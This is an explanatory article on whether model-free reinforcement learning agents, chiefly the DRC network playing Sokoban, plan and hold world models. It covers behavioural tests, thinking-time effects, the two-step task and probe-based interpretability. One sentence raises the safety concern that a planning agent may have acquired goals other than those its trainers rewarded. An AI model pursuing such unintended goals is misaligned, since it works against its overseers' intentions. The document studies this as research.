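# Implicit planning and world models inside model-free reinforcement learning agents

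## What counts as planning in an agent trained without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts on its environment, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. Designers give some agents a model of the environment, or a way to learn one, and a procedure for planning with it. They give a "model-free" agent neither, and simply train its neural network on reward. Since 2019 several research groups have reported that model-free agents can nevertheless form plans, and that their networks encode at least part of how the environment works. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of network playing one puzzle game, Sokoban. How much it proves depends on what one means by "plan" and "world model", and researchers have not all used these terms in the same way.

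### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning usually divides time into discrete steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece in a board game. The agent receives an observation of that state and takes an action, then the state changes and the agent receives a reward. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes this change as a probability distribution, p(s′ | s, a), which gives the chance of each possible next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π(a | h), which assigns a probability to each available action a given the history h of observations so far. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network.

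A good policy has to look past the next reward. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the DeepMind study that started this line of work, set it at 0.97, which makes a reward thirty moves away worth about 40% of the same reward now. Because the return isn't known in advance, the network also produces a value estimate, v(h), which is a learned guess at the return the agent will collect from here if it keeps following its current policy.

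Model-based methods first build a model of the environment and then plan with it. The standard example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The third gives a policy and a value estimate for any hidden state. Before each real move, Monte Carlo tree search applies the dynamics function repeatedly along different imagined lines of play, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and the agent uses the result to choose its move. The model is an explicit part of MuZero's design, but its contents are only loosely constrained.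 Training pushes the hidden states to yield correct rewards, values and policies, but does not require them to match the true state of the game.

Model-free methods update the policy, the value estimate or both directly from experience, without a model. When MuZero appeared, they had the best results on Atari games but were far behind the best methods in chess and Go, where precise lookahead matters. These results made it natural to assume that an agent without a model could not plan.

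The Sokoban agents learn by a model-free method called actor-critic training, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate the critic. After an action a, the method changes the network's weights in proportion to

(G − v(h)) ∇ log π(a | h).

The second factor, the gradient of the log-probability of the action, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in the same situation. The first factor sets the sign and size of the step. If the critic estimated a return of 6 and the agent collected 8, the difference is +2, and the action becomes more probable. If it had collected 3, the difference would be −3, and the action would become less probable. The critic's estimate also moves towards the actual return.

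The formula contains the rewards received, the value estimate, and the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. In practice, Guez and colleagues cut the return short and replaced the missing rewards with a later value estimate, corrected for experience gathered by slightly outdated copies of the policy, and added small terms that keep the policy exploratory and its outputs moderate. Neither the formula nor these changes penalise a wrong prediction of the next state, and the value estimate predicts only a single number. If this training teaches the agent how the environment changes, it must do so indirectly, because a policy that uses that knowledge gets more reward.

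### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there, and if the corner holds no target the level is lost, although play may continue for another hundred moves. In the version Guez and colleagues used, the player gets 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.01 for every move. These rewards can encourage mistakes, because pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, even if that box then blocks the way for the others.

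Sokoban is also formally hard. Joseph Culberson, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proved in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) that for any Turing machine with a finite tape, one can build a Sokoban level that is solvable exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. Sokoban is thus at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Papers on learned planning often cite this theorem, but it concerns levels of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that small levels are hard. Four boxes and a player on an open 8 by 8 board have about 38 million possible arrangements, few enough for an ordinary program to list. The better reasons to use small levels as a test of planning are that mistakes can be irreversible and that the levels are too varied for memorised solutions to help.

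That variety comes from Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels. As Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, lay out, each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 grid, whose outer ring is wall. The levels come in three sets:

| Set | Levels | How the designers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Straight from the level generator |
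| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | Levels that a small trained network failed in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium levels that a larger trained network failed in ten attempts |

"Hard" here means hard for earlier networks of the same family, and a hard level doesn't necessarily need a long or subtle solution. The medium levels are those that a small network failed to solve with its memory wiped at every move.

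The networks are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs, or DRCs, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a network with a memory and learned gates that control what the memory keeps and overwrites. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and updates it by convolution, applying the same small filter of weights at every position. In the DRC, each grid position corresponds to a square on the board and holds a stack of 32 numbers in each layer. A channel is the set of numbers at the same place in the stack across all squares. Together, these numbers form the network's spatial hidden state. The filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so information mostly spreads from a square to its neighbours. A mechanism called pool-and-inject also summarises the whole grid and feeds the summary back to every square.

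A DRC(D, N) has D such layers and runs through all of them N times for each move. One run is a tick. If s is the hidden state left over from the previous move, i the encoded picture of the board and f a pass through all the layers, then a network with three ticks computes

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

before it acts. The top layer's output also feeds the bottom layer at the next tick. The DRC(3,3), with three layers and three ticks, thus performs nine layers of computation in sequence for every move, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, point out. A last, small part of the network converts the result into action probabilities and a value estimate. Because s′ carries over to the next move, a computation begun on one move can continue on the next.

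No part of this design generates candidate moves, simulates them or compares their outcomes. The design suits the game well because its memory is shaped like the board and it applies the same rule to every square. Guez and colleagues credit that spatial memory with a good part of the network's success. The network has between one and two million weights, depending on the version. This is tiny by current standards, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want to study how it works internally.

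### Rival definitions of planning

Guez and colleagues note that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, typically by looking ahead through possible future situations. By that standard, a model-free agent cannot plan. They ask whether a definition should also exclude a deep network that has been trained on examples of a planner at work until it reproduces the planner's choices almost perfectly. Something close to this may have happened in MuZero. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search on Atari games to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose the moves, it still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training.

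Guez and colleagues therefore define planning by what an agent does. They expect a planner to handle new situations drawn from an enormous range of possibilities, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. Experimenters can measure the effect of extra thinking time in a DRC by adding thinking steps, which are moves at the start of a level when they make the agent stand still while its network keeps computing.

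Anyone can test a behavioural definition from outside the agent, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the extreme example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. It would not be useful to say that this program has a model of the game. A stored table would fail on new Sokoban levels, so the first of the three tests rules it out. A large set of learned rules of thumb is much harder to rule out, because such rules might generalise and might even take several ticks to apply.

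That worry led Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, to define planning by an agent's internal processes. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This differs from the usual reinforcement-learning definition only in that the agent can predict consequences without a separate, identifiable model. They argue that this stays close to usage in neighbouring fields. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and neuroscientists speak of choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes methods that use a model during training to improve a policy that afterwards acts without one. On their map of existing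 agents, AlphaZero (MuZero's predecessor) has known rules and a hand-written search, MuZero has a learned model and a hand-written search, and only the DRC has neither an explicit model nor a hand-written search.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of actions, perhaps abstract ones, that the agent intends to take. A search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. An agent can have a plan without searching. For example, an agent that marks out a route for each box by a fixed rule and then follows it has a plan, provided that changing the marked route would change where the boxes go. If it also drops a route that turns out to run into a wall and marks another, it meets Bush and colleagues'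 requirement for evaluation. It would meet Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter definition of search only if it compared several routes and took the one with the best predicted outcome.

Whether an agent searches matters because search improves as it evaluates more plans and tends to carry over well to unfamiliar problems. An agent that searches may therefore stay competent where one with a fixed rule would fail. Taufeeque and colleagues also raise the safety concern that an agent which reasons its way towards goals may have acquired goals other than the ones its trainers rewarded. In 2024 they judged the evidence from inside the network conclusive for a plan but very weak for search, although the agent's behaviour did suggest search.

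### World models, state representations and unused information

"World model" is used even more loosely. Zhu's October 2026 survey of the term finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a bare policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. The core idea in model-based reinforcement learning is narrower. There, a world model is information that predicts the environment's next state from the current state and an action, an internal counterpart of p(s′ | s, a). A state representation encodes the current state internally and need not predict how it will change. In Sokoban, a state representation could encode that a box is on a given square, while a world model would predict that pushing the box left moves it one square left unless a wall is in the way.

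Li and colleagues use "world model" for what is, on this usage, a state representation, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Their account is still the most careful available on what it takes for a network to contain such a thing. They picture a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the living room, an observation function α turns it into camera images, and the network turns images into motor commands in two stages, f₁ and then f₂. The activations in the middle contain a model M, say the robot's position on a floor plan, if some simple function g reads M off those activations correctly:

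φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here φ maps the real room to the position on the plan. The equation means that reading the position from the network's activations gives the same answer as looking at the room. The function g has to be simple, since a complex one could compute the position itself. In practice, researchers usually train a linear probe as g, which is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations.

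Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could compute it from the input, and "emergent" only if no such function could compute it from the output. Sokoban shows why the first condition matters. The agent sees the whole board, so a probe that finds the boxes' current positions in its activations only recovers information already in the input. A probe that finds where the boxes will go twenty moves later recovers information that the board does not directly show.

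The remaining condition is that the model be "causal", meaning that the network must use the information as well as contain it. Suppose the middle activations fall into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ holds a perfect floor plan and the second stage of the network takes its input only from Z₂. A probe would find the floor plan, but the floor plan would have no effect on how the robot drives. This is a realistic concern because, with enough activations to choose from, some linear function will match some fact about the world by luck. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information through an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights, and check whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the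 experimenters fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and at another value it wrote unfavourable text.

To show that a Sokoban agent plans, one has to find a sequence of future actions in its network, show that the sequence cannot simply be read from the input, and show that altering it changes where the boxes go. To show that the agent has a world model, one must also find information in the network about what each action would do. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), who have looked most closely at the DRC's weights, describe only "some components of a transition model".

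In Sokoban, the reward comes from the rules of the game, but many AI systems are trained on rewards that come from people's ratings, choices or reactions, or from a learned predictor of these. If reward alone can lead a network to encode part of how a puzzle works, could rewards from people lead a network to encode how those people think and behave?

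## Testing behaviour: new levels, little data and extra time to think

The first evidence that the DRC plans came from three behavioural tests by Guez and colleagues, which looked only at how it played. Other researchers later repeated the thinking-time test and also noticed that, oddly, the agent walks in circles on some levels before it starts.

### Unfamiliar levels

Chess and Sokoban have far too many positions for a network to learn the value of each one. Guez and colleagues reasoned that a network that only fits a function to the positions it has seen will predict badly on others, whereas a planner can search ahead from any position. They therefore trained several kinds of network on Boxoban's unfiltered levels and measured how many unseen levels each could solve. A step in the table is one move in the game.

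| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory shaped like the board, three ticks per move | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Very deep convolutional network, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plainer convolutional network, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned simulator that imagines 15 moves ahead | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM | Memory with no spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
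| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers that spread values across a map | 12% | 56% |

I2A, ATreeC and VIN all have a planning procedure built into the network's architecture, and all did worse than the plain CNN. The comparison is a little unfair to I2A, although the 90% originally reported for it is still below the CNN's score. That result used a simulator trained beforehand and new levels generated throughout training, while Guez and colleagues trained the simulator from scratch alongside the policy on a fixed set of levels.

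So a network can play Sokoban well without a built-in planning procedure. These results are much weaker evidence that the DRC plans, because the ResNet solved 96% of the levels and had no memory with which to carry a plan from one move to the next. The ResNet might make a new plan at every move, or it might have learned very good rules of thumb. The gap between the two networks is larger on harder levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own versions of both on unfiltered levels for two billion steps. The ResNet came close to the DRC(3,3) on levels of the same kind (97.9% against 99.3%) but solved far fewer medium ones (59.4% against 76.6%).

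A larger, nine-layer DRC trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computing. A conventional tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Few training levels and extra boxes

An agent that has learned the rules of its environment and can reason from them should need fewer examples than one that has to learn good moves directly, just as the rules of chess are much quicker to learn than the value of every position. To test this, Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and then to 1,000, reusing the same levels many times during training. They compared the generalisation gaps of the DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1). The generalisation gap is the share of training levels a network solves minus the share of unseen levels it solves.

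With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for the DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the DRC(1,1). The larger network, DRC(3,3), had the smaller gap even though it has more room to memorise. With 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share of even the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues think this is because a small set contains too few easy levels for an agent to start on, and an agent that never solves a level gets no reward to learn from.

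Although the agents trained on few different levels, they still got a great deal of practice. A convolutional network also applies the same rule at every square, so 10,000 levels with 64 playable squares each give it 640,000 local situations to learn from. As a control, Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to copy an expert player's moves, without reward, and the DRC(3,3) again generalised better. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the network's shape and size, regardless of the training method. This doesn't rule out planning, because a network might learn to plan by copying a planner, but the small gap alone is weak evidence of it.

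The trained networks were also tested on levels with seven boxes instead of four. The DRC(3,3) solved 3.5 percentage points fewer levels and the DRC(1,1) 18.5 fewer. The reported loss for I2A in the same test was 34%. The networks can't have memorised solutions for seven boxes, since they had never seen more than four. However, a rule that deals with one box at a time would also work on seven boxes, as long as the boxes don't block each other.

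### Time to think

Extra time to think should help an agent that plans, but not one that picks each move directly from the current board. It should help especially in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. Across five DRC agents tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, this raised the share solved by about 5 percentage points. A plain LSTM did not improve, although it also had a memory and kept running during the extra steps, so extra thinking time does not help every recurrent network.

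Later studies have found the same result. Bush and colleagues gave their own DRC between zero and five thinking steps and found that the extra steps helped on both medium and hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps let their DRC(3,3) solve an extra 4.7% of levels, and that the gain was slightly smaller with sixteen.

Thinking steps helped most on levels with long optimal solutions. The benefit did not depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, must examine to solve a level, which suggests that the DRC works rather differently from A*.

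Thinking steps also helped on levels where the agent could score an early point with a move that made the level unsolvable. In one example, the agent without thinking steps first pushed box C one square to the right. It then tried to bring box A to its target, which blocked box B from reaching its own. After six thinking steps, the same agent took A to its target first, which left room for B and C. Across the levels solved only with thinking steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four moves too early.

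Some of the gain comes from standing still, which stops the agent from making a push in its first few moves that makes the level unsolvable. But even without thinking steps, the agent took more than six moves on average to get its first box onto a target, so Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that in many cases the extra time must have led it to a better solution.

They then measured the effect at different points in training. Most of it appeared during the first 70 million of the two billion steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, even as the agent got better at the medium levels. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned better heuristics for medium levels, rules of thumb that pick a good move without working out its consequences. This makes thinking time harder to use as a test of planning, because a small effect might mean that the agent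 doesn't plan, that it has already finished planning, or that it has learned to do well without planning.

More thinking time did not always help. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on levels designed by people. On most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped the agent a little, and more steps gave no further benefit. The agent solved one level only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. A search that kept the best plan found so far would not get worse in this way.

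### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, it loses 0.1 points for every move, ten times as much as in the original study. But a loop also gives the network more ticks before it has to commit itself, and they suspected that the agent was pacing to gain time.

The timing of the loops fits this idea. Most begin within the first five moves of a level, when the agent has the most left to work out and a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops.

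The researchers ran a more direct test on 13,702 loops recorded on medium levels, counting overlapping loops as one. Just before the agent would have begun a loop of N moves, they made it stand still for N moves instead. Either way, the board and the agent's position end up the same, and the network has run for the same number of ticks. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then took the same path as after the real loop for at least 30 moves, the median length of a whole solution on the training levels. For most loops, then, walking the loop instead of standing still made little difference to what the agent did next.

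They also checked whether the agent soon paced again. In the N moves after a real loop, 98.8% of runs contained no new loop, partly because overlapping loops had already been merged into one. When thinking steps replaced the loop, 82.4% of runs contained no loop in the next N moves. This lower figure is more informative, because the agent had been about to pace in every one of these runs.

The network uses the extra time whether or not its pacing is deliberate, but it is less clear that the agent paces in order to think. Its output might waver until its calculations settle, and training might never have removed the wavering because it does little harm. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that their ResNet, trained for just as long, almost never loops, so training can remove harmful loops. This comparison is weak because the ResNet has no memory. When it returns to the same position, it is likely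 to repeat the same moves and get stuck, so loops harm it much more than they harm the DRC. A classifier trained on the DRC's activations could also barely detect when the agent was in a loop, which does not support the idea that pacing is a deliberate strategy.

### How a habit can look like planning

Psychologists have also tried to tell planning from habit by behaviour alone, and one of their most popular experiments shows how this can go wrong. In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to place a, and B to place b, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other place. There the person makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of getting a reward drift over time, so the person has to keep learning which choices are best.

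Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a reduced version of the two-step task in which the usual transition happens 80% of the time and there is no second choice. Suppose an agent starts by valuing both options and both places at 0.5, and moves an estimate halfway towards each new result. It chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition, and gets a reward of 1.

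A simple model-free agent credits the option it chose:

value of A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The value of B is still 0.5, so the agent leans towards A again. A model-based agent credits the place where it found the reward, so b rises to 0.75 and a stays at 0.5. It then uses its knowledge of the transitions to work out what each option is worth:

value of A = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55

value of B = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70

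It leans towards B, the option it did not choose, because B is the better way to get to b. Researchers therefore record how often a subject repeats its last choice after each kind of trial:

| Last trial | Simple model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
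| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) tested a small LSTM, trained with a model-free actor-critic method, on a version of this task. The usual transition happened 75% of the time. One place gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities were assigned at random at the start of each ten-trial episode. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, the researchers froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new episode only through changes in its activations. Its choices matched the model-based column of the table.

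The same group built on this idea in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018). They argue that slow, reward-driven changes to a network's weights can create a second, faster learning algorithm in its activations, and that part of the brain may work like this. A later review, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), lists "model-based" behaviour on the two-step task among the findings Wang and colleagues' model explains. When Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, they cited the 2018 paper as earlier support for the idea that ordinary recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour.

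Akam and colleagues had already given a reason for caution about such results by simulating an agent that follows a fixed rule. The agent chooses A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. This rule reproduces every entry in the model-based column, yet the agent never predicts where an option will lead. Ordinary model-free learning can find the rule if the agent treats the last trial's result as part of its current situation. Once the agent has learned the rule, it never needs to change it, even when the better place changes.

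This agent is fairly easy to detect, because only the most recent trial affects its choice. A more refined agent keeps a running estimate of which place is currently better. If it starts from even odds, one reward in b raises the probability that b is the better place to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. It then usually picks the option that goes with the better place. Its choices resembled the planner's even over many trials. At its best settings it also earned about as much as the planner, which got a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the simple model-free agent. Training on reward could therefore favour this habit as much as planning.

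An agent has even less reason to plan in the original task, where the planner and the simple model-free agent each earned a reward on about 56% of trials. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) also found that planning brought no advantage there.

The refined agent has a state representation, since it keeps track of which place is better. It has no world model in the strict sense, because nothing in it predicts the effect of choosing A or B. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network worked similarly. This was possible because the network could remember where the last reward came from, and the links between options and places never changed during training. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports their suspicion. Its experiments indicate that the activations of such agents work as belief states,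 which are running estimates of facts the agent can't observe directly, and it offers this as an explanation of the model-based behaviour.

The statistics can mislead even when the agent has no clever habit. In the reduced task, the simplest model-free agent also seemed to take the kind of transition into account, although its learning rule ignores transitions. An agent that strongly prefers one option has usually picked the right one and will probably pick it again. The right option leads to a usual transition and a reward on 64% of trials, and to a rare transition and a reward on only 4%. For the wrong option, both figures are 16%. Rewards after usual transitions therefore tend to come when the agent already has a strong preference, so it repeats its choice more often after them and seems to respond to the transition. Akam and colleagues found that this false signal disappears if the analysis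 also accounts for whether the last choice was correct.

They suggested other ways to tell these habits from planning. One is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A starts leading mostly to b. A habit that bases the next choice on where the last reward was found then stops working, while a planner only has to update its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that used such reversals for this reason. Another way is to record brain activity.

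### What heuristics could explain in Sokoban

Learned heuristics could account for most of the DRC's success on new levels, with small training sets, and on levels with extra boxes. All the Boxoban levels come from the same generator, and rules such as "never push a box into an empty corner" are as useful on new levels as on old ones. The ResNet's high score on unfiltered levels and the copying experiment both suggest that a suitable network can learn many such rules.

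The thinking-time results rule out a heuristic that the network finishes in a single move, but not one that takes longer. For example, a network could mark the player's square as reachable, then mark every free neighbour of a marked square at each tick until it has marked every square the player can get to. Its answer would improve with time, and winding levels would take longer, even though it never compares two plans. However, the need to pass information across the board can't fully explain the results. The DRC's nine layers of computation per move are enough to carry a signal in a straight line across a board eight squares wide, and its pool-and-inject mechanism is faster still. Taufeeque and colleagues add that their ResNet takes in a much larger area in one pass and still plays worse, though they call this weak evidence.

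The agent's behaviour on levels with a tempting early push is harder to explain by heuristics. The agent has to pass up a push that would score a point now but block another box later. A heuristic that gets this right after a few more ticks has to contain information about where both boxes will go, so it's hard to say how it differs from a plan. The process could still fall short of search if the network revises one set of routes without ever comparing several.

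Some of the agent's failures look like those of a heuristic. Besides the level it lost when it had more time, Taufeeque and colleagues describe one where it endlessly tries to put two boxes onto the same target. They took the agent's behaviour as a sign of search, but could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

Reversing the rules, as in the improved two-step task, would not show whether these agents plan or act from habit. The rules of Sokoban never changed during training, so the agents were not trained to adapt to new ones, and an agent that planned with a fixed world model would fail just as a habitual one would. Researchers can study the inside of the DRC far more easily than a brain, because they can read every activation and change any of them while the agent plays.

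## Reading a plan in the activations and changing it

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) in three steps. They tried to decode the agent's future moves from its activations, tracked how the decoded moves changed from tick to tick, and then altered the activations to see whether the agent would act differently. They trained their own agent for 250 million moves on unfiltered Boxoban levels, and it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Its input was a code for each square rather than a picture, and the code gave which of seven things the square held, such as a wall, a box or an empty target.

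### Two labels for every square

Before training a probe, experimenters have to decide what it should look for. The obvious candidate is a list of the agent's next moves. Bush and colleagues expected something more local, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, and because the DRC keeps a separate stack of numbers for every square. They guessed that the network would store its plan like arrows on a map, and defined two labels for each square:

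- Agent approach direction: the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next enters the square.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label takes one of five values: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. NEVER means the event will not happen again before the level ends. The first label concerns the agent entering a square and the second concerns a box leaving it, because in this game the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

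A small board with no inner walls shows how the labels work:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | target |
| 2 | player | box | | |
| 3 | | | | |

The quickest solution takes five moves. The player steps right twice, which pushes the box along row 2 to d2. It then goes down to c3, right to d3 and up to d2, and this last step pushes the box onto the target. If the agent plays this way, the labels at the start are:

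| Square | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| b2 | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| c2 | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| c3 | DOWN | NEVER |
| d3 | RIGHT | NEVER |
| d2 | UP | UP |
| The other seven | NEVER | NEVER |

After the first move, both labels on b2 change to NEVER, because neither the player nor the box will come back there.

These labels depend on the agent's route as well as the board. The agent could also push the box up first and then along the top row, which takes seven moves. The box labels at the start would then be UP on b2 and RIGHT on b1 and c1. Experimenters therefore have to let the agent finish the level, then work backwards to label each position it passed through. A probe that gets the labels right at the start has predicted what this particular agent will do.

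### What the probes could read

Each layer of the DRC holds 32 numbers per square in its cell state, the part of an LSTM that serves as its longer-term memory. A "1x1 probe" takes these 32 numbers, g, and computes a score for each label k:

score of k = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and the probe picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has 160 weights. A "3x3 probe" also uses the eight neighbouring squares, so it has 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer and each of the two kinds of label, using the activations after the third tick of each move. The agent played 3,000 levels for training, which gave about 107,000 positions, and another 1,000 levels for testing. The probes had too few weights to memorise much of such a large training set.

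A good score would still not show that the network has a plan. The activations contain information about the current board, and a probe might compute the labels from that even if the network never looked ahead. For example, it could use the facts that nobody ever pushes a box off a wall and that a box beside an empty target will often go onto it. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board as a baseline. This tests Li and colleagues' condition for a "learned" model.

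The choice of score also matters, because most squares have the label NEVER. On the small board, a probe that always predicts NEVER is right about boxes on nine squares out of twelve. On the real boards it would be right on about nine in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For a single label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

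F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare arrow counts as much as NEVER. On the small board, the probe that always predicts NEVER has an F1 of 0.86 for NEVER and zero for RIGHT and UP. Its average over these three labels is 0.29, although it is right 75% of the time.

Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each label produces these results, where the ranges cover the network's three layers:

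| Label and probe | From the activations | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1x1 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3x3 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1x1 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3x3 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the probes on the activations. The network therefore seems to store the information about each square at that square's own position. The baseline is fairly weak, however, because a linear probe on the raw board can't follow a route around a corner. A small non-linear network might predict a good deal more. The comparison shows that the labels can't simply be read from the input, but something other than a planner might still be able to compute them.

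Bush and colleagues also tried other labels. Labels that leave out direction, and record only whether the agent will enter a square or push a box off it, were only slightly easier to read, so the network does appear to hold the directions. To look for a list of future moves, they trained probes with 10,240 weights on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These did only a little better than probes on the raw board.

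The network thus seems to represent routes but not the order in which the agent will deal with the boxes. The arrows give only the order of the pushes along one route. Whether this counts as a "sequence of future actions" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. In a revised version of their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues read it loosely, requiring only that a simple function can compute each future action from the network's present activations and the board position in which the agent will take that action.

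### How the plan takes shape

When Bush and colleagues applied the box probe to every square at once, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. Some arrows were wrong or missing, sometimes in the middle of a route. Most mistakes concerned the agent's own walking, especially where it wasn't pushing anything, and they usually disappeared within a few moves. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the boxes' routes first and then fills in the walking.

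On the hand-made levels they used for these pictures, some routes grew forward from a box over successive ticks, and others grew backward from a target until they met a route growing forward. Several routes could grow in the same tick because convolution updates every square at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a classical method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time. Bidirectional search suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points. MuZero and most other planning agents search only forward.

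Routes also changed when they could not work. In one level, the first tick produced a short route that took a box down a corridor. Pushing the box into the corridor would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not then have reached the side it had to push from next, or another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for the first three ticks, although one of them could reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the other box had a route to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires.

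These are selected examples, so they show that the network can revise a route but not how often it does so. To measure improvement over many levels, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Because they compared the plan with the agent's own later behaviour rather than a correct solution, this shows only that the plan came to match more closely what the agent would do. But the agent also solves more levels after thinking steps, which suggests that its plans improve.

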